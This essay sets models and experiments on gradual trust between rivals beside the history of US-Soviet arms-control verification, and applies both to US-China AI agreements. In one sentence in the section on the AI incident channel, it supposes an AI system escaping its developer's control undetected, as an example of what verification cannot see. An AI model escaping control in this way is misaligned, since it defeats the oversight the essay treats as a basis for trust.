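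Forsberg replies by comparing Germany with Japan, which wanted Moscow to return some of the Kurile Islands that the Soviet Union had occupied in 1945. Japan was about as powerful as Germany, and the islands mattered less to Soviet security than East Germany did, yet Gorbachev gave way only to Germany. Forsberg argues that this was because the Soviet and German leaders had come to trust each other, while the Soviet and Japanese leaders had not.

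The comparison does not rule out weakness as the cause. East Germany was collapsing whatever Moscow did, while nothing threatened Moscow's hold on the islands, so differences in local power could explain both results. Forsberg's case also concerns Soviet trust in Germany, whereas Kydd's test concerns American trust in the Soviet Union. Forsberg provides better evidence by citing the historian David Shumaker, who points out that earlier Soviet leaders had responded to similar pressures in fundamentally different ways, and that Gorbachev chose not to use the means he still had in the region to disrupt unification. Economic decline made some retreat likely, but the retreat did not have to be so peaceful.

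The dispute affects what Washington could properly infer from the concessions. If decline would have forced any Soviet leader to make them, even an opportunist would have done so, and they were not evidence of good intentions. American officials could then have counted on Soviet restraint only while the weakness lasted. Neither the United States nor China is now in a comparable decline, so concessions on Gorbachev's scale are less likely, but any that came would be better evidence of good intentions. Two years is therefore closer to the shortest time great powers have taken to change their minds about each other than to the typical time.

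### Reassuring a rival through choices at home

American opinion had started to shift before the missile treaty. In 1986 Gorbachev released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. Over the next two years he relaxed censorship, legalized some private business and let more Soviet Jews emigrate. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, later recalled that Sakharov's release made an impression on some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. Kydd's theory does not easily explain why such large changes came first, because it predicts that deeply mistrustful rivals will begin with small ones.

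Political scientists have since extended the model to domestic policy. Cutting an arsenal is dangerous for a mistrustful state because the result depends on what the rival does next, but the value of freeing a dissident or reforming an economy depends mainly on whether the government wants the reform. Let *β* be the share of the payoff from a first step that the rival cannot affect. For that share, a reliable state gets 2 if it acts and 1 if it doesn't. A reliable state certain that the rival will exploit the rest gets 2*β* − (1 − *β*) from acting and *β* from doing nothing. It therefore acts whenever *β* is above one-half, however little it trusts the rival and however large the step is. The signal then has no upper size limit, so the state doesn't need to measure the step so finely.

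The lower limit still applies, because a reform reveals something only if an opportunist would dislike it. Preferences in domestic and foreign policy are only loosely connected, and what reassures a rival depends on what that rival fears. In 1958, Gamal Abdel Nasser's crackdown on Egyptian Communists encouraged American officials to repair relations with him, although it was not a liberal reform.

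Both conditions can be hard to satisfy in AI policy. A country that makes its AI companies guard their models against theft and report accidents benefits whatever its rival does. But an opportunist would want the same protection, so the rival would learn little from the rule about how the country would behave abroad. The rival would learn much more from a limit on the country's own training runs, since an opportunist would hate it. However, how much the limit would set the country back depends heavily on whether the rival uses the time to move ahead, which brings back the risk that domestic signals were supposed to avoid.

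### Starting small and raising the stakes

When no single concession is both safe and informative, two states can take many steps instead of one. The economist Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) models partners who are unsure of each other, choose the stakes of their relationship together, and can each betray the other at any time. They generally start with low stakes and raise them over time. If both partners are trustworthy, they can build up cooperation however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

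A simplified model shows what limits how fast trust can grow. *Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) describes a game in which one party sets the stakes each period and the other decides whether to cooperate or betray. Cooperation gives each party an amount equal to the stakes. Betrayal gives the betrayer a multiple of the stakes and ends the relationship. Suppose each period is a year and next year's income is worth 90 per cent as much as this year's. Cooperating for ever at full stakes is then worth 10 years' income, so a partner that could gain only 8 years' income by betraying is reliable, but one that could gain 20 will betray sooner or later.

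The first party would like an opportunist to betray it early, while the stakes are low. If the stakes are now a tenth of their full level, the opportunist gets 2 by betraying at once. But if it expects full stakes next year, it will wait, because cooperating for 0.1 now and betraying for 20 next year is worth 18.1 today. It will betray now only if next year's stakes are at most 5.6 per cent higher than this year's. At that rate, the stakes take 43 years to reach their full level.

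Meeting more often does not speed up the process. Even if the parties reviewed the stakes every month, the fastest permissible growth would still be only 5.7 per cent a year. Hua and Watson prove more generally that the stakes still start small and rise gradually even as the time between decisions shrinks to nothing. The pace depends on how long an opportunist is prepared to wait, which faster communication or quicker inspections do not change.

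An impatient opportunist is easier to expose. If it values next year's income at only half of this year's, the stakes can grow by 90 per cent a year without tempting it to wait, and they reach their full level in four years. A race towards a technology that both sides expect to be decisive could make states this impatient. But impatience also makes good partners scarcer. Permanent cooperation is now worth only 2 years' income instead of 10, so the partner that could gain 8 years' income by betrayal also becomes an opportunist.

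Stakes can also rise faster when both sides are in doubt. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999), neither partner knows the other's type, and the relationship develops differently than when only one side is in doubt. An opportunist that waits for higher stakes risks being betrayed first. If it puts that risk at 10 per cent a year, the stakes in the example can grow by 17 per cent a year, and the increase takes 15 years instead of 43.

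### Why a schedule has to bind

In Watson's commitment paper, the partners can commit to a plan, and good and bad types separate quickly. The types separate more slowly in the renegotiation paper, which assumes that the partners can revise their plan whenever they both prefer another.

The example above shows why. Stakes start at a tenth of their full level and grow by 5 per cent a year, and every opportunist betrays in the first year because waiting is not worthwhile. A partner that is still cooperating in the second year must therefore be reliable, and both sides would gain by skipping the rest of the schedule and moving to full stakes. But an opportunist that expects them to do so will cooperate in the first year and betray in the second, when the stakes are ten times as high, so the partners learn nothing from the first year.

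A quick test therefore requires the partners to go slowly even after they have stopped doubting each other. If they cannot commit to that, the opportunists have to drop out gradually, leaving enough doubt at each stage to stop the partners from skipping ahead, so the uncertainty lasts through most of the process. Part of the time it takes to build trust is thus due to a *commitment problem*, a state's inability to bind itself to a promise it will later want to break. Here, unusually, the promise is to remain cautious with a partner that has earned confidence.

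A binding schedule would shorten the period of doubt, but the partners still could not cooperate fully at once, because the stakes must rise slowly enough for opportunists to prefer an early betrayal. This is a reason for an AI agreement to fix in advance when each limit or right of inspection takes effect, and to make the timetable hard to speed up as well as hard to abandon. Leaders will want to speed it up after a good first year, and they can usually do so.

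### Does gradual trust work with real people?

In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) tested whether starting small is worth the delay. They recruited 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz and made each a sender or a receiver. In every round, a sender could keep a safe payoff or trust the receiver at a low, medium or high level. If the sender chose to trust, the receiver could either return the trust, which paid both more than the safe option, or default, which paid the receiver still more but left the sender worse off. Each round had a three-in-four chance of leading to another with the same partner. The receiver's later payoffs shrank from round to round, so a purely selfish receiver would eventually default. One receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust.

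Other students played the same game without the low and medium levels, so senders had to trust fully or not at all. The experiment compared the two versions under four sets of conditions. The table shows what share of human receivers would have to be trustworthy for full trust to be worth the risk, and what share of the possible joint gains players achieved.

| Conditions | Trustworthy share needed | Joint gains, gradual | Joint gains, all or nothing |
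|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4% | 33% | 46% |
| Larger loss from a default | 15% | 27% | 31% |
| Smaller gain from returned trust | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| Smaller gain, and three in eight receivers always default | 42% | 13% | 1% |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. When trusting fully was a reasonable gamble, the option to start small did harm. Senders spent rounds testing receivers whom they would otherwise have trusted at once, and receivers were less trustworthy than in the all-or-nothing game. When full trust was very risky, few senders offered it, and small steps made some cooperation possible.

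The students' behaviour mostly matched the theory. Between 54 and 69 per cent of senders in the gradual games opened with low trust, and the theory's cautious strategies earned senders more than the alternatives. Hua and Watson mention a similar result by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, whose subjects chose the stakes in a two-round game and started small to establish cooperation.

Raising the stakes slowly can help even when nobody has a reason to cheat. *One Step at a Time* reports an experiment in which each participant decided whether to contribute a required amount to a joint project. Some groups faced a high requirement from the start, others jumped from a low requirement to a high one, and the rest moved up gradually. The groups that moved up gradually coordinated best once the requirement was high, so starting low was not enough by itself, and the size of the later increases also mattered.

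The United States and China resemble the last row of Kartal and colleagues' table more than the first, because each thinks the other may well be an opportunist and a betrayal over AI could do great harm. In that situation, small steps are better than waiting for enough trust to sign a large agreement. But the students in that row achieved only 13 per cent of what full cooperation would have given them, even though they could see every default immediately. Two governments would also have to find out whether a default had occurred.

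## From advance notice to on-site inspection, 1963 to 2026

For most of the Cold War, Washington and Moscow argued about how each could check whether the other had broken an agreement. They started by exchanging messages and eventually counted warheads inside each other's missile bases. The table lists the main steps.

| Year signed | Agreement | What each side revealed | Who received it | Years since last step |
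|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline | Whatever its leader chose to send | The other leader | – |
| 1971 | Nuclear accidents agreement | Nuclear accidents, and missile tests aimed towards the other country | The other government | 8 |
| 1972 | Incidents at Sea | Dangerous naval exercises | The other navy | 1 |
| 1972 | SALT I | Missile launchers, left unhidden from satellites | The other side's intelligence services | 0 |
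| 1975 | Helsinki Final Act | Land exercises of more than 25,000 troops | 34 other states | 3 |
| 1986 | Stockholm Document | Exercises of 13,000 troops or more, with inspection on demand | 34 other states | 11 |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | Every ground-launched missile of medium range, with inspection of its bases | The other side's inspectors | 1 |
| 1991 | START | Long-range missiles and bombers, with inspection | The other side's inspectors | 4 |
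| 2010 | New START | The same, plus the actual number of warheads on each missile | The other side's inspectors | 19 |

### Quarrels over inspection, 1955 to 1963

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "open skies", a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to let each other photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet Union refused. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), two Soviet foreign ministry officials, wrote in their history *Verification* that Moscow feared the photographs would help the United States aim its nuclear weapons. The Americans had far more nuclear weapons at the time, so accurate aim might have let them destroy the Soviet arsenal in a first strike.

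This reflected a dispute over whether inspection or disarmament should come first. The Americans would not give up weapons until they could check that the Soviet Union was doing the same. The Soviet government would not admit inspectors until disarmament was under way, because inspectors who arrived earlier would collect intelligence while every weapon stayed in place. The United States had also opposed foreign inspectors in the past. In the 1920s, when the Soviet Union was proposing international inspection, the State Department told American delegates that the United States would not tolerate it, according to instructions quoted by Kokeyev and Androsov.

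The two sides came closest to agreeing on inspections when they discussed a ban on nuclear tests. In 1958 scientists from eight countries, meeting in Geneva, recommended a network of listening posts, with visits by inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The governments then haggled over the number of visits. In July 1960 Moscow offered three a year, while Washington and London wanted 20. By early 1963 Moscow was offering two or three and the West wanted seven. They also disagreed about how many automatic seismic stations to place on each other's soil, with Moscow offering three and the West asking for seven.

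The two sides did not close the gap. In August 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions from a distance. The treaty did not ban underground tests and has no provision for inspection. Soviet leaders had offered in 1960 to admit a few foreign inspectors, before any of the steps in the table, but they did not accept compulsory inspection until 26 years later.

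The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline, a direct teletype link, the same summer, because messages between John Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. It did not oblige either leader to disclose anything. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft leaving their carriers were going to help a damaged American ship. Soviet officers might otherwise have mistaken the flights for an attack.

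### Advance notice and satellites, 1971 to 1979

In the 1971 accidents agreement, each government promised to use the hotline to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Each also promised to announce missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction. The two navies' ships had sometimes collided while shadowing each other. In the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, the navies promised to give a few days' warning of dangerous exercises and not to stage mock attacks. Their officers met every year to review recent incidents, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended many other contacts.

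A day after the naval agreement, the two governments signed SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither side had to admit inspectors. Each relied on national technical means, such as its own satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. This worked because a missile silo is large and takes a long time to build. The limits the two governments could agree on depended largely on what their sensors could detect. Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, and SALT I did not limit warheads.

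SALT II, signed in 1979, tried to make more things visible. For example, bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles had to look different from other bombers from the outside. Complaints went to a joint commission created in 1972. The United States never ratified SALT II, but both sides said they would respect it. By a 1987 Soviet count, the two SALT agreements had led the Soviet Union to dismantle 616 missile launchers and bombers and the United States 290. SALT also produced definitions, counting rules and officials who knew how to use them, all of which later treaties needed.

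Advance notice of military exercises on land came with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states promised to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead. In the Soviet Union this applied only within 250 kilometres of its European borders, according to the U.S. State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*. Inviting foreign observers was optional, and no state could check what another had announced. In 1981 the Soviet Union held a huge exercise near Poland, where the government faced a mass opposition movement. The United States complained that the notice left out required details such as troop numbers. Kokeyev and Androsov concede that without agreed verification, each side had a pretext to accuse the other of breaking its word.

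### Inspectors at the gate, 1986 to 1991

The conference that produced compulsory inspection opened in Stockholm in January 1984. Its mandate, agreed in Madrid the previous year, was to find verifiable measures covering Europe as far east as the Urals. NATO proposed on-site inspection in the first week. For the next 18 months the delegates argued about whether to produce practical measures at all or mainly declarations.

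By then Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power and replaced his long-serving foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. In January 1986 he said Moscow would accept on-site inspection as part of a disarmament programme. The Soviet delegation in Stockholm held out until late summer and then agreed. The 35 states stopped the conference clock on 19 September to stay within their deadline, and adopted the document on the 22nd.

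Any of the 35 states could now demand an inspection if it doubted another was following the rules. The host had 24 hours to reply and 36 hours to let the team in, and it could not delay the visit by disputing the reasons for it. Four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect from the ground, the air or both. The host could close off sensitive installations, and no state had to accept more than three inspections a year. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that Moscow had never before given a foreign power an automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep inside its territory. In August 1987 an American team used this right to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

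The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed that December. It abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them. Inspectors checked the lists, watched crews destroy the missiles, returned to former bases at short notice, and kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. A total ban was relatively easy to check, because finding even one missile would have proved a violation.

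START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of July 1991, was harder to verify than the INF Treaty because it allowed each side to keep thousands of warheads. Inspectors had to count the weapons that were allowed as well as confirm that banned ones were gone. Negotiators began work in June 1982 and took nine years, including more than a year when the talks had stopped. They borrowed much of the INF Treaty's system of declarations and inspections. In 1992 the United States, Russia and 22 other countries also revived Eisenhower's idea by signing the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights over each other's territory, 37 years after Moscow had first refused.

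American resistance to on-site inspection grew as Soviet resistance faded. Kokeyev and Androsov complain that governments which had long demanded such inspection were now asking for exceptions. In 1989, for example, Moscow proposed short-notice inspections of warships that might carry nuclear cruise missiles. Washington doubted that such a system could work and turned down a joint trial. The United States had been enthusiastic about inspection in the 1950s partly because it expected Moscow to refuse.

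### Violations and what they cost

The 1972 treaty on missile defences let each side build new early-warning radars only at the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because a radar farther inland might also guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood deep inside Siberia and pointed across Soviet territory.

The long dispute over its purpose damaged other agreements. The Reagan administration cited Soviet violations when it gave up the SALT II limits in May 1986. Later that year it exceeded one of those limits by equipping a 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles. Kokeyev and Androsov dismiss the charges of Soviet violations as a "campaign". Moscow made its own charges about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

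Yet the two governments signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing. In the model of trust described earlier, where a reliable state never cheats, one observed violation reduces trust to zero. But Washington already trusted Moscow so little that Krasnoyarsk mainly strengthened the case for better verification. Reagan's favourite Russian proverb was "trust, but verify", and the treaty he signed allowed more inspection than any earlier treaty.

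The radar held up START for longer. Moscow let American members of Congress tour the site in 1987, and they left doubting that it could guide interceptors. The administration kept its finding anyway and said it would not sign a treaty on long-range weapons while the radar remained. In September 1989 Moscow agreed to demolish it, and a month later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar had violated the ABM Treaty. The two countries signed START within two years. The admission showed that the new Soviet leaders would give up something valuable to correct a breach, though it did not repair the record of the leaders who had ordered the radar. The case fits well with Downs and Jones's exception for governments that break with their country's past.

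In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile that the INF Treaty prohibited. Russia denied it and made accusations in return. Thirteen years of inspections under the treaty had confirmed that Moscow destroyed its old missiles, but they ended on schedule in 2001 and could not detect what it built afterward. Neither side had a right to visit the other's bases to settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

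### New START's record

START expired in December 2009, and for the next 16 months the United States and Russia could not inspect each other's arsenals. Negotiators drafted its successor, New START, in less than a year, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. American inspectors arrived in Russia for the first visit on 13 April, according to the U.S. State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011).

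START had assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. Under New START, Russia and the United States declared how many warheads each missile really carried, and inspectors chose a missile to check. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, compared with 28 short-notice inspections under START. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that inspectors could sometimes collect in one visit what had previously taken two, and that Russia had far fewer sites left to inspect.

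In the first exchange of figures, the United States declared 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers, and Russia declared 1,537 on 521, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*. Russia was already below the warhead limit. In 2011 each country used all 18 of its inspections. Within little more than a year of the treaty's start, they had also exchanged over 2,300 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Rose Gottemoeller, the American official in charge, said that when Russia announced an inspection, the United States would announce one a day or so later.

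Both sides met the limits by the February 2018 deadline. By March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic stopped the visits, they had carried out 328 inspections, four more than the full quota for nine years. They eventually exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

The inspections never resumed. In February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years, but Russia invaded Ukraine a year later, and in August 2022 it barred American inspectors, complaining that its own inspectors could not get equal access. It then called off a November meeting of the treaty's joint commission because of American policy on Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association. On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing inspections. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation three weeks later, and by March Russia had stopped sending notifications.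 The Washington Times (2023) reported that the United States stopped most of its own notifications on 1 June, though it kept announcing missile launches. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's numerical limits.

American officials could still estimate whether Russia was doing so. The State Department judged that Russia's warhead count was probably below 1,550 at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess was too small to matter militarily, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. For 2024, the department reported "high confidence" that Russia had made no large-scale breach, but said Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but they cannot show how many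 warheads a missile carries. Without inspectors, the United States became much less likely to notice a small violation, though it was still very likely to notice a large one.

### After the expiry

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump declined and did not try to negotiate a replacement before the treaty lapsed, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The United States called for a new agreement that would include China. Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked.

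When those six months were up, the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* found no sign of talks, and its source said Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said in July that Washington had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles quickly and to refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons. His account, reported in the Russian state broadcaster's *Гатилов: СНВ-3 не был продлен в феврале из-за позиции Вашингтона* (2026), blames Washington alone for the treaty's end. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

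Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, discussed nuclear weapons and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration contains no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it also contains no timetable.

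The two countries therefore lost their system for checking long-range weapons over about six years, in roughly the reverse of the order in which they had built it. Inspections ended first, then regular meetings and notifications, and finally the limits themselves. Notice of missile launches, which dates back to 1971, continued after the inspections ended.

### Did each step need the one before?

One reading of this history is that trust and verification grew gradually, so that Moscow could not have accepted inspectors in 1987 without first getting used to hotlines, notifications and satellites. The sequence offers some support for this, since Stockholm grew directly out of Helsinki, and its mandate for verifiable measures dates from 1983, before Gorbachev came to power. Kokeyev and Androsov write that the negotiators of the INF Treaty and START drew on experience with SALT when drafting the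 rules on satellites. Practice also seems to have sped up drafting, since START took nine years and New START less than one.

But the timing of the breakthrough is hard to explain this way. NATO asked for on-site inspection in January 1984, when the Helsinki Final Act was already more than eight years old and SALT I almost twelve, yet the Soviet delegation refused for more than two and a half years. In the meantime, the leadership in Moscow changed. Gorbachev publicly accepted inspection in January 1986, and the INF Treaty was signed 23 months later. The first inspectors arrived at the missile bases only 16 months after he agreed, in February 1987, to negotiate the treaty separately from other disputes.

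Kokeyev and Androsov believe that the delay was avoidable. In their view, Soviet caution made sense while the United States was far stronger, but became an "anachronism" when the two arsenals drew level around 1970. They argue that the two sides could have agreed on stricter verification in the 1970s, and cite a 1976 treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, which allowed foreign observers at some explosion sites. The treaty is limited evidence, because it was still unratified when they wrote. They also worked for the government that had changed the policy, and had reason to make its predecessors look foolish. But they were criticizing their own ministry's past conduct, which officials seldom do without some basis.

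The two readings explain different things. Earlier agreements help explain why the negotiators could work so quickly after 1986, because they started with definitions, experienced staff and known points of dispute. Those agreements don't explain why Moscow changed its mind in 1986 rather than in 1976. For most of the 25 years, negotiators were waiting for a government in Moscow that wanted inspection, and better instruments would not have brought that government to power sooner.

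The end of New START is further evidence against the idea that each successful step in building trust makes the next one safer. Nine years of full inspections did not stop Russia from shutting the system down over a war that had nothing to do with whether either side was cheating on warheads. The inspections had produced plenty of evidence about missiles, but very little about what either government would do if the two fell out over something else.

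This history covers only one pair of rivals, and it cannot show how fast two governments might have moved if both had wanted inspection from the start. It does suggest that a long series of confidence-building measures is not enough to bring about inspection and may not be necessary for it, though some of the measures' lasting results are useful.

### The US-China channel beside its predecessors

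Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, places the AI incident channel between the United States and China at the bottom of this sequence. The channel and the accompanying dialogue do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they include no verification or enforcement. Lonergan therefore classifies them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, and judges them by whether they could make accidental escalation less likely.

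The AI channel is closer in purpose to the 1971 accidents agreement than to the 1963 hotline, with which people often compare it. Leaders could use the hotline for anything, whereas the accidents agreement and the AI channel concern specific dangerous events. An article in Lawfare proposed an AI agreement modeled on the 1971 one. The new agreement could also require each country to announce major training runs and the deployment of new military AI systems.

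The 1971 agreement had two advantages that the AI channel so far lacks. It named the events that called for a message, and the receiving government could detect some of those events itself. Its satellites and radars would detect a missile launch whether or not the other side had announced it, so each government could check the notices against its own observations and learn how reliable they were. An AI system that escapes its developer's control inside a data centre may leave nothing for a foreign sensor to detect. If Beijing receives no alerts for three years, it will not know whether America had no serious incidents or had some and did not report them.

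Washington and Beijing may also disagree about what counts as an incident. Lonergan notes that both worry about AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that China also considers the security of its government and the Communist Party. If a model spread political material that China forbids, Beijing could treat it as a security incident even if Washington considered it ordinary news.

Disputes over Taiwan have interrupted other US-China channels. The two countries' militaries have discussed safety at sea since 1998 under an agreement that resembles Incidents at Sea but has fewer rules. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take it as a model, arguing that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something practical. But China suspended those talks in 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives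 visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. The two governments also met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The Soviet and American navies, by contrast, kept meeting through some of the worst years of the Cold War. If Beijing or Washington is willing to suspend the AI channel in protest, it is most likely to be suspended during a crisis, when they would need it most.

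China may also have the weaker side's reasons for secrecy, as Moscow did in 1955. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less motive to accept limits because it has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. A government that believes it is behind in AI could expect foreign inspectors to learn more from its data centres than its own inspectors would learn abroad, or fear that inspections would show Washington which chips and suppliers to target next. If Kokeyev and Androsov are right about parity, Beijing might become more willing to accept inspection as the gap narrows, regardless of how well the incident channel works.

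Advance notice of large AI training runs would be the nearest equivalent of the Helsinki rules on military exercises. An exercise of 25,000 troops is hard to hide from satellites, but the lack of agreed checks still led to accusations. The size and purpose of a training run are much harder to see from outside. If Washington and Beijing adopted such notices without a way to check them, they could expect similar disputes with less evidence to resolve them. The 35 states at Stockholm avoided this by agreeing on notice and inspection in the same document.

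## How long it takes to build the capacity to inspect

Once Moscow had accepted on-site inspection, both governments needed people who could carry it out. The first inspectors under the INF Treaty, which abolished medium-range missiles, were at work less than seven months after the signing. Other verification systems took decades to build, and some are still unfinished. Technical work explains part of the difference, but the longest delays were usually political.

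### An inspectorate in seven months

When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, American officers had inspected a Soviet exercise under the Stockholm rules only once, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, part of an official history. The treaty allowed the two sides more than 340 inspections in its first full year.

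A small military task force spent four weeks deciding who should carry out the inspections. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the task force had good reasons to put the inspectors inside an existing part of the Defense Department, which already had managers and supplies, but a separate agency could compete for its own people and money. Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988, and the existing Defense Nuclear Agency provided its logistics. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie became director on 1 February, and about 40 staff arrived a week later.

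By mid-March the agency had found 200 inspectors. The agency was new, but much of its expertise had taken decades to build. Lajoie, a former army attaché in Moscow, knew there was no time to develop a full training programme or detailed procedures, so he chose team leaders whose judgment he trusted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Setting Up An Agency*. Most of these leaders had at least 15 years' service and spoke Russian. Treaty negotiators and Soviet specialists taught a first course, and military linguists completed an intensive course in Russian. Other recruits came from the American missile units that the treaty would disband, so they knew what the inside of a missile base looked like.

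The negotiators had left many practical matters out of the treaty. In three week-long meetings, Lajoie and the head of the Soviet inspectorate, Vladimir Medvedev, settled more than a hundred of them, from refuelling aircraft to whether an inspector could carry a flashlight. Almendron (2019), which reproduces the official history, also reports that the host had nine hours to get inspectors to whichever site they named, and that commercial airlines were too slow. Leasing aircraft would have cost over $50 million a year, so the Air Force supplied them.

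Practice inspections began on 7 April. Two senior officers wanted to postpone them because some team leaders were unavailable, but Lajoie refused, since the Senate might approve the treaty within weeks. American teams played Soviet inspectors at all 31 American sites. They spoke Russian, worked from the treaty's site diagrams and usually went through each site twice. Robert Yablonski, a senior escort, later said it had been in the country's interest to make its mistakes before the real inspections started.

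The treaty took effect on 1 June and the first teams left on 1 July. They had 60 days to check the Soviet declarations at about 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, an average of two inspections a day. The Air Force flew 85 missions to transport them, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Some equipment took longer. At Votkinsk in the Urals, Americans watched the gate of a factory that had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the permitted SS-25. The second stages of the two missiles differed in size by no more than six inches. Lajoie said in *The INF Treaty*, a talk given after the first inspections, that the United States had still not shipped the large X-ray machine that would show what was inside each missile canister. Until it arrived, inspectors measured the rail cars and canisters from outside and could look inside a canister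 eight times a year. These checks were weaker than X-raying, but they let the inspectors start on time.

The agency applied what it had learned to later treaties. It grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994, according to Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Its officers used the same kind of practice inspections to prepare for a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and in December 1993 they ran one to train inspectors from Moldova.

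### The Joint Verification Experiment

In the summer of 1988, American and Soviet scientists also measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try to settle a dispute about the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The treaty, signed in July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations around the world could easily detect a test of that size, but the two governments disagreed about how accurately the stations could measure it.

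Seismologists estimate the power of an explosion, *q*, from the magnitude of the waves it sends through the Earth, *M*:

*M* = *A* + *B* × log *q* + correction.

The numbers *A* and *B* come from past explosions of known power. The United States had taken its figures mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan does not weaken them as much, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an equal American one. The correction is meant to remove this difference. Without it, the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965.

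In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific advisers agreed that yield estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction, but they chose one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any explosion. As a result, tests near the limit could appear to exceed it, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to allow properly for geology. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, concluded that with the best correction, the Soviet results fell within the scatter expected if every test had kept to the limit.

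Officials also misdescribed the uncertainty. Seismic estimates were supposed to be accurate to within a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test would measure between 75 and 300 kilotons 95 per cent of the time. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at up to 300 kilotons. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and was just as likely to measure above 600, so no government could have relied on getting a low estimate.

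*Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, took the opposing view that the remote methods then in use were not accurate enough for effective verification. That was a reasonable criticism of measurements from one kind of wave at an uncalibrated site, but both weaknesses could be corrected. Combining three independent measurements, each accurate to within a factor of two, reduces the random error to a factor of 1.5. A 150-kiloton test would then usually measure between 100 and 225 kilotons.

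Calibration required Soviet data. Under the 1974 treaty, each side would tell the other the true power of two tests from each testing area, but only after ratification. Senators hesitated to approve the treaty because the measurements were uncertain, and without their approval the United States could not get the data that would have made the measurements more certain. The exchange took place in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

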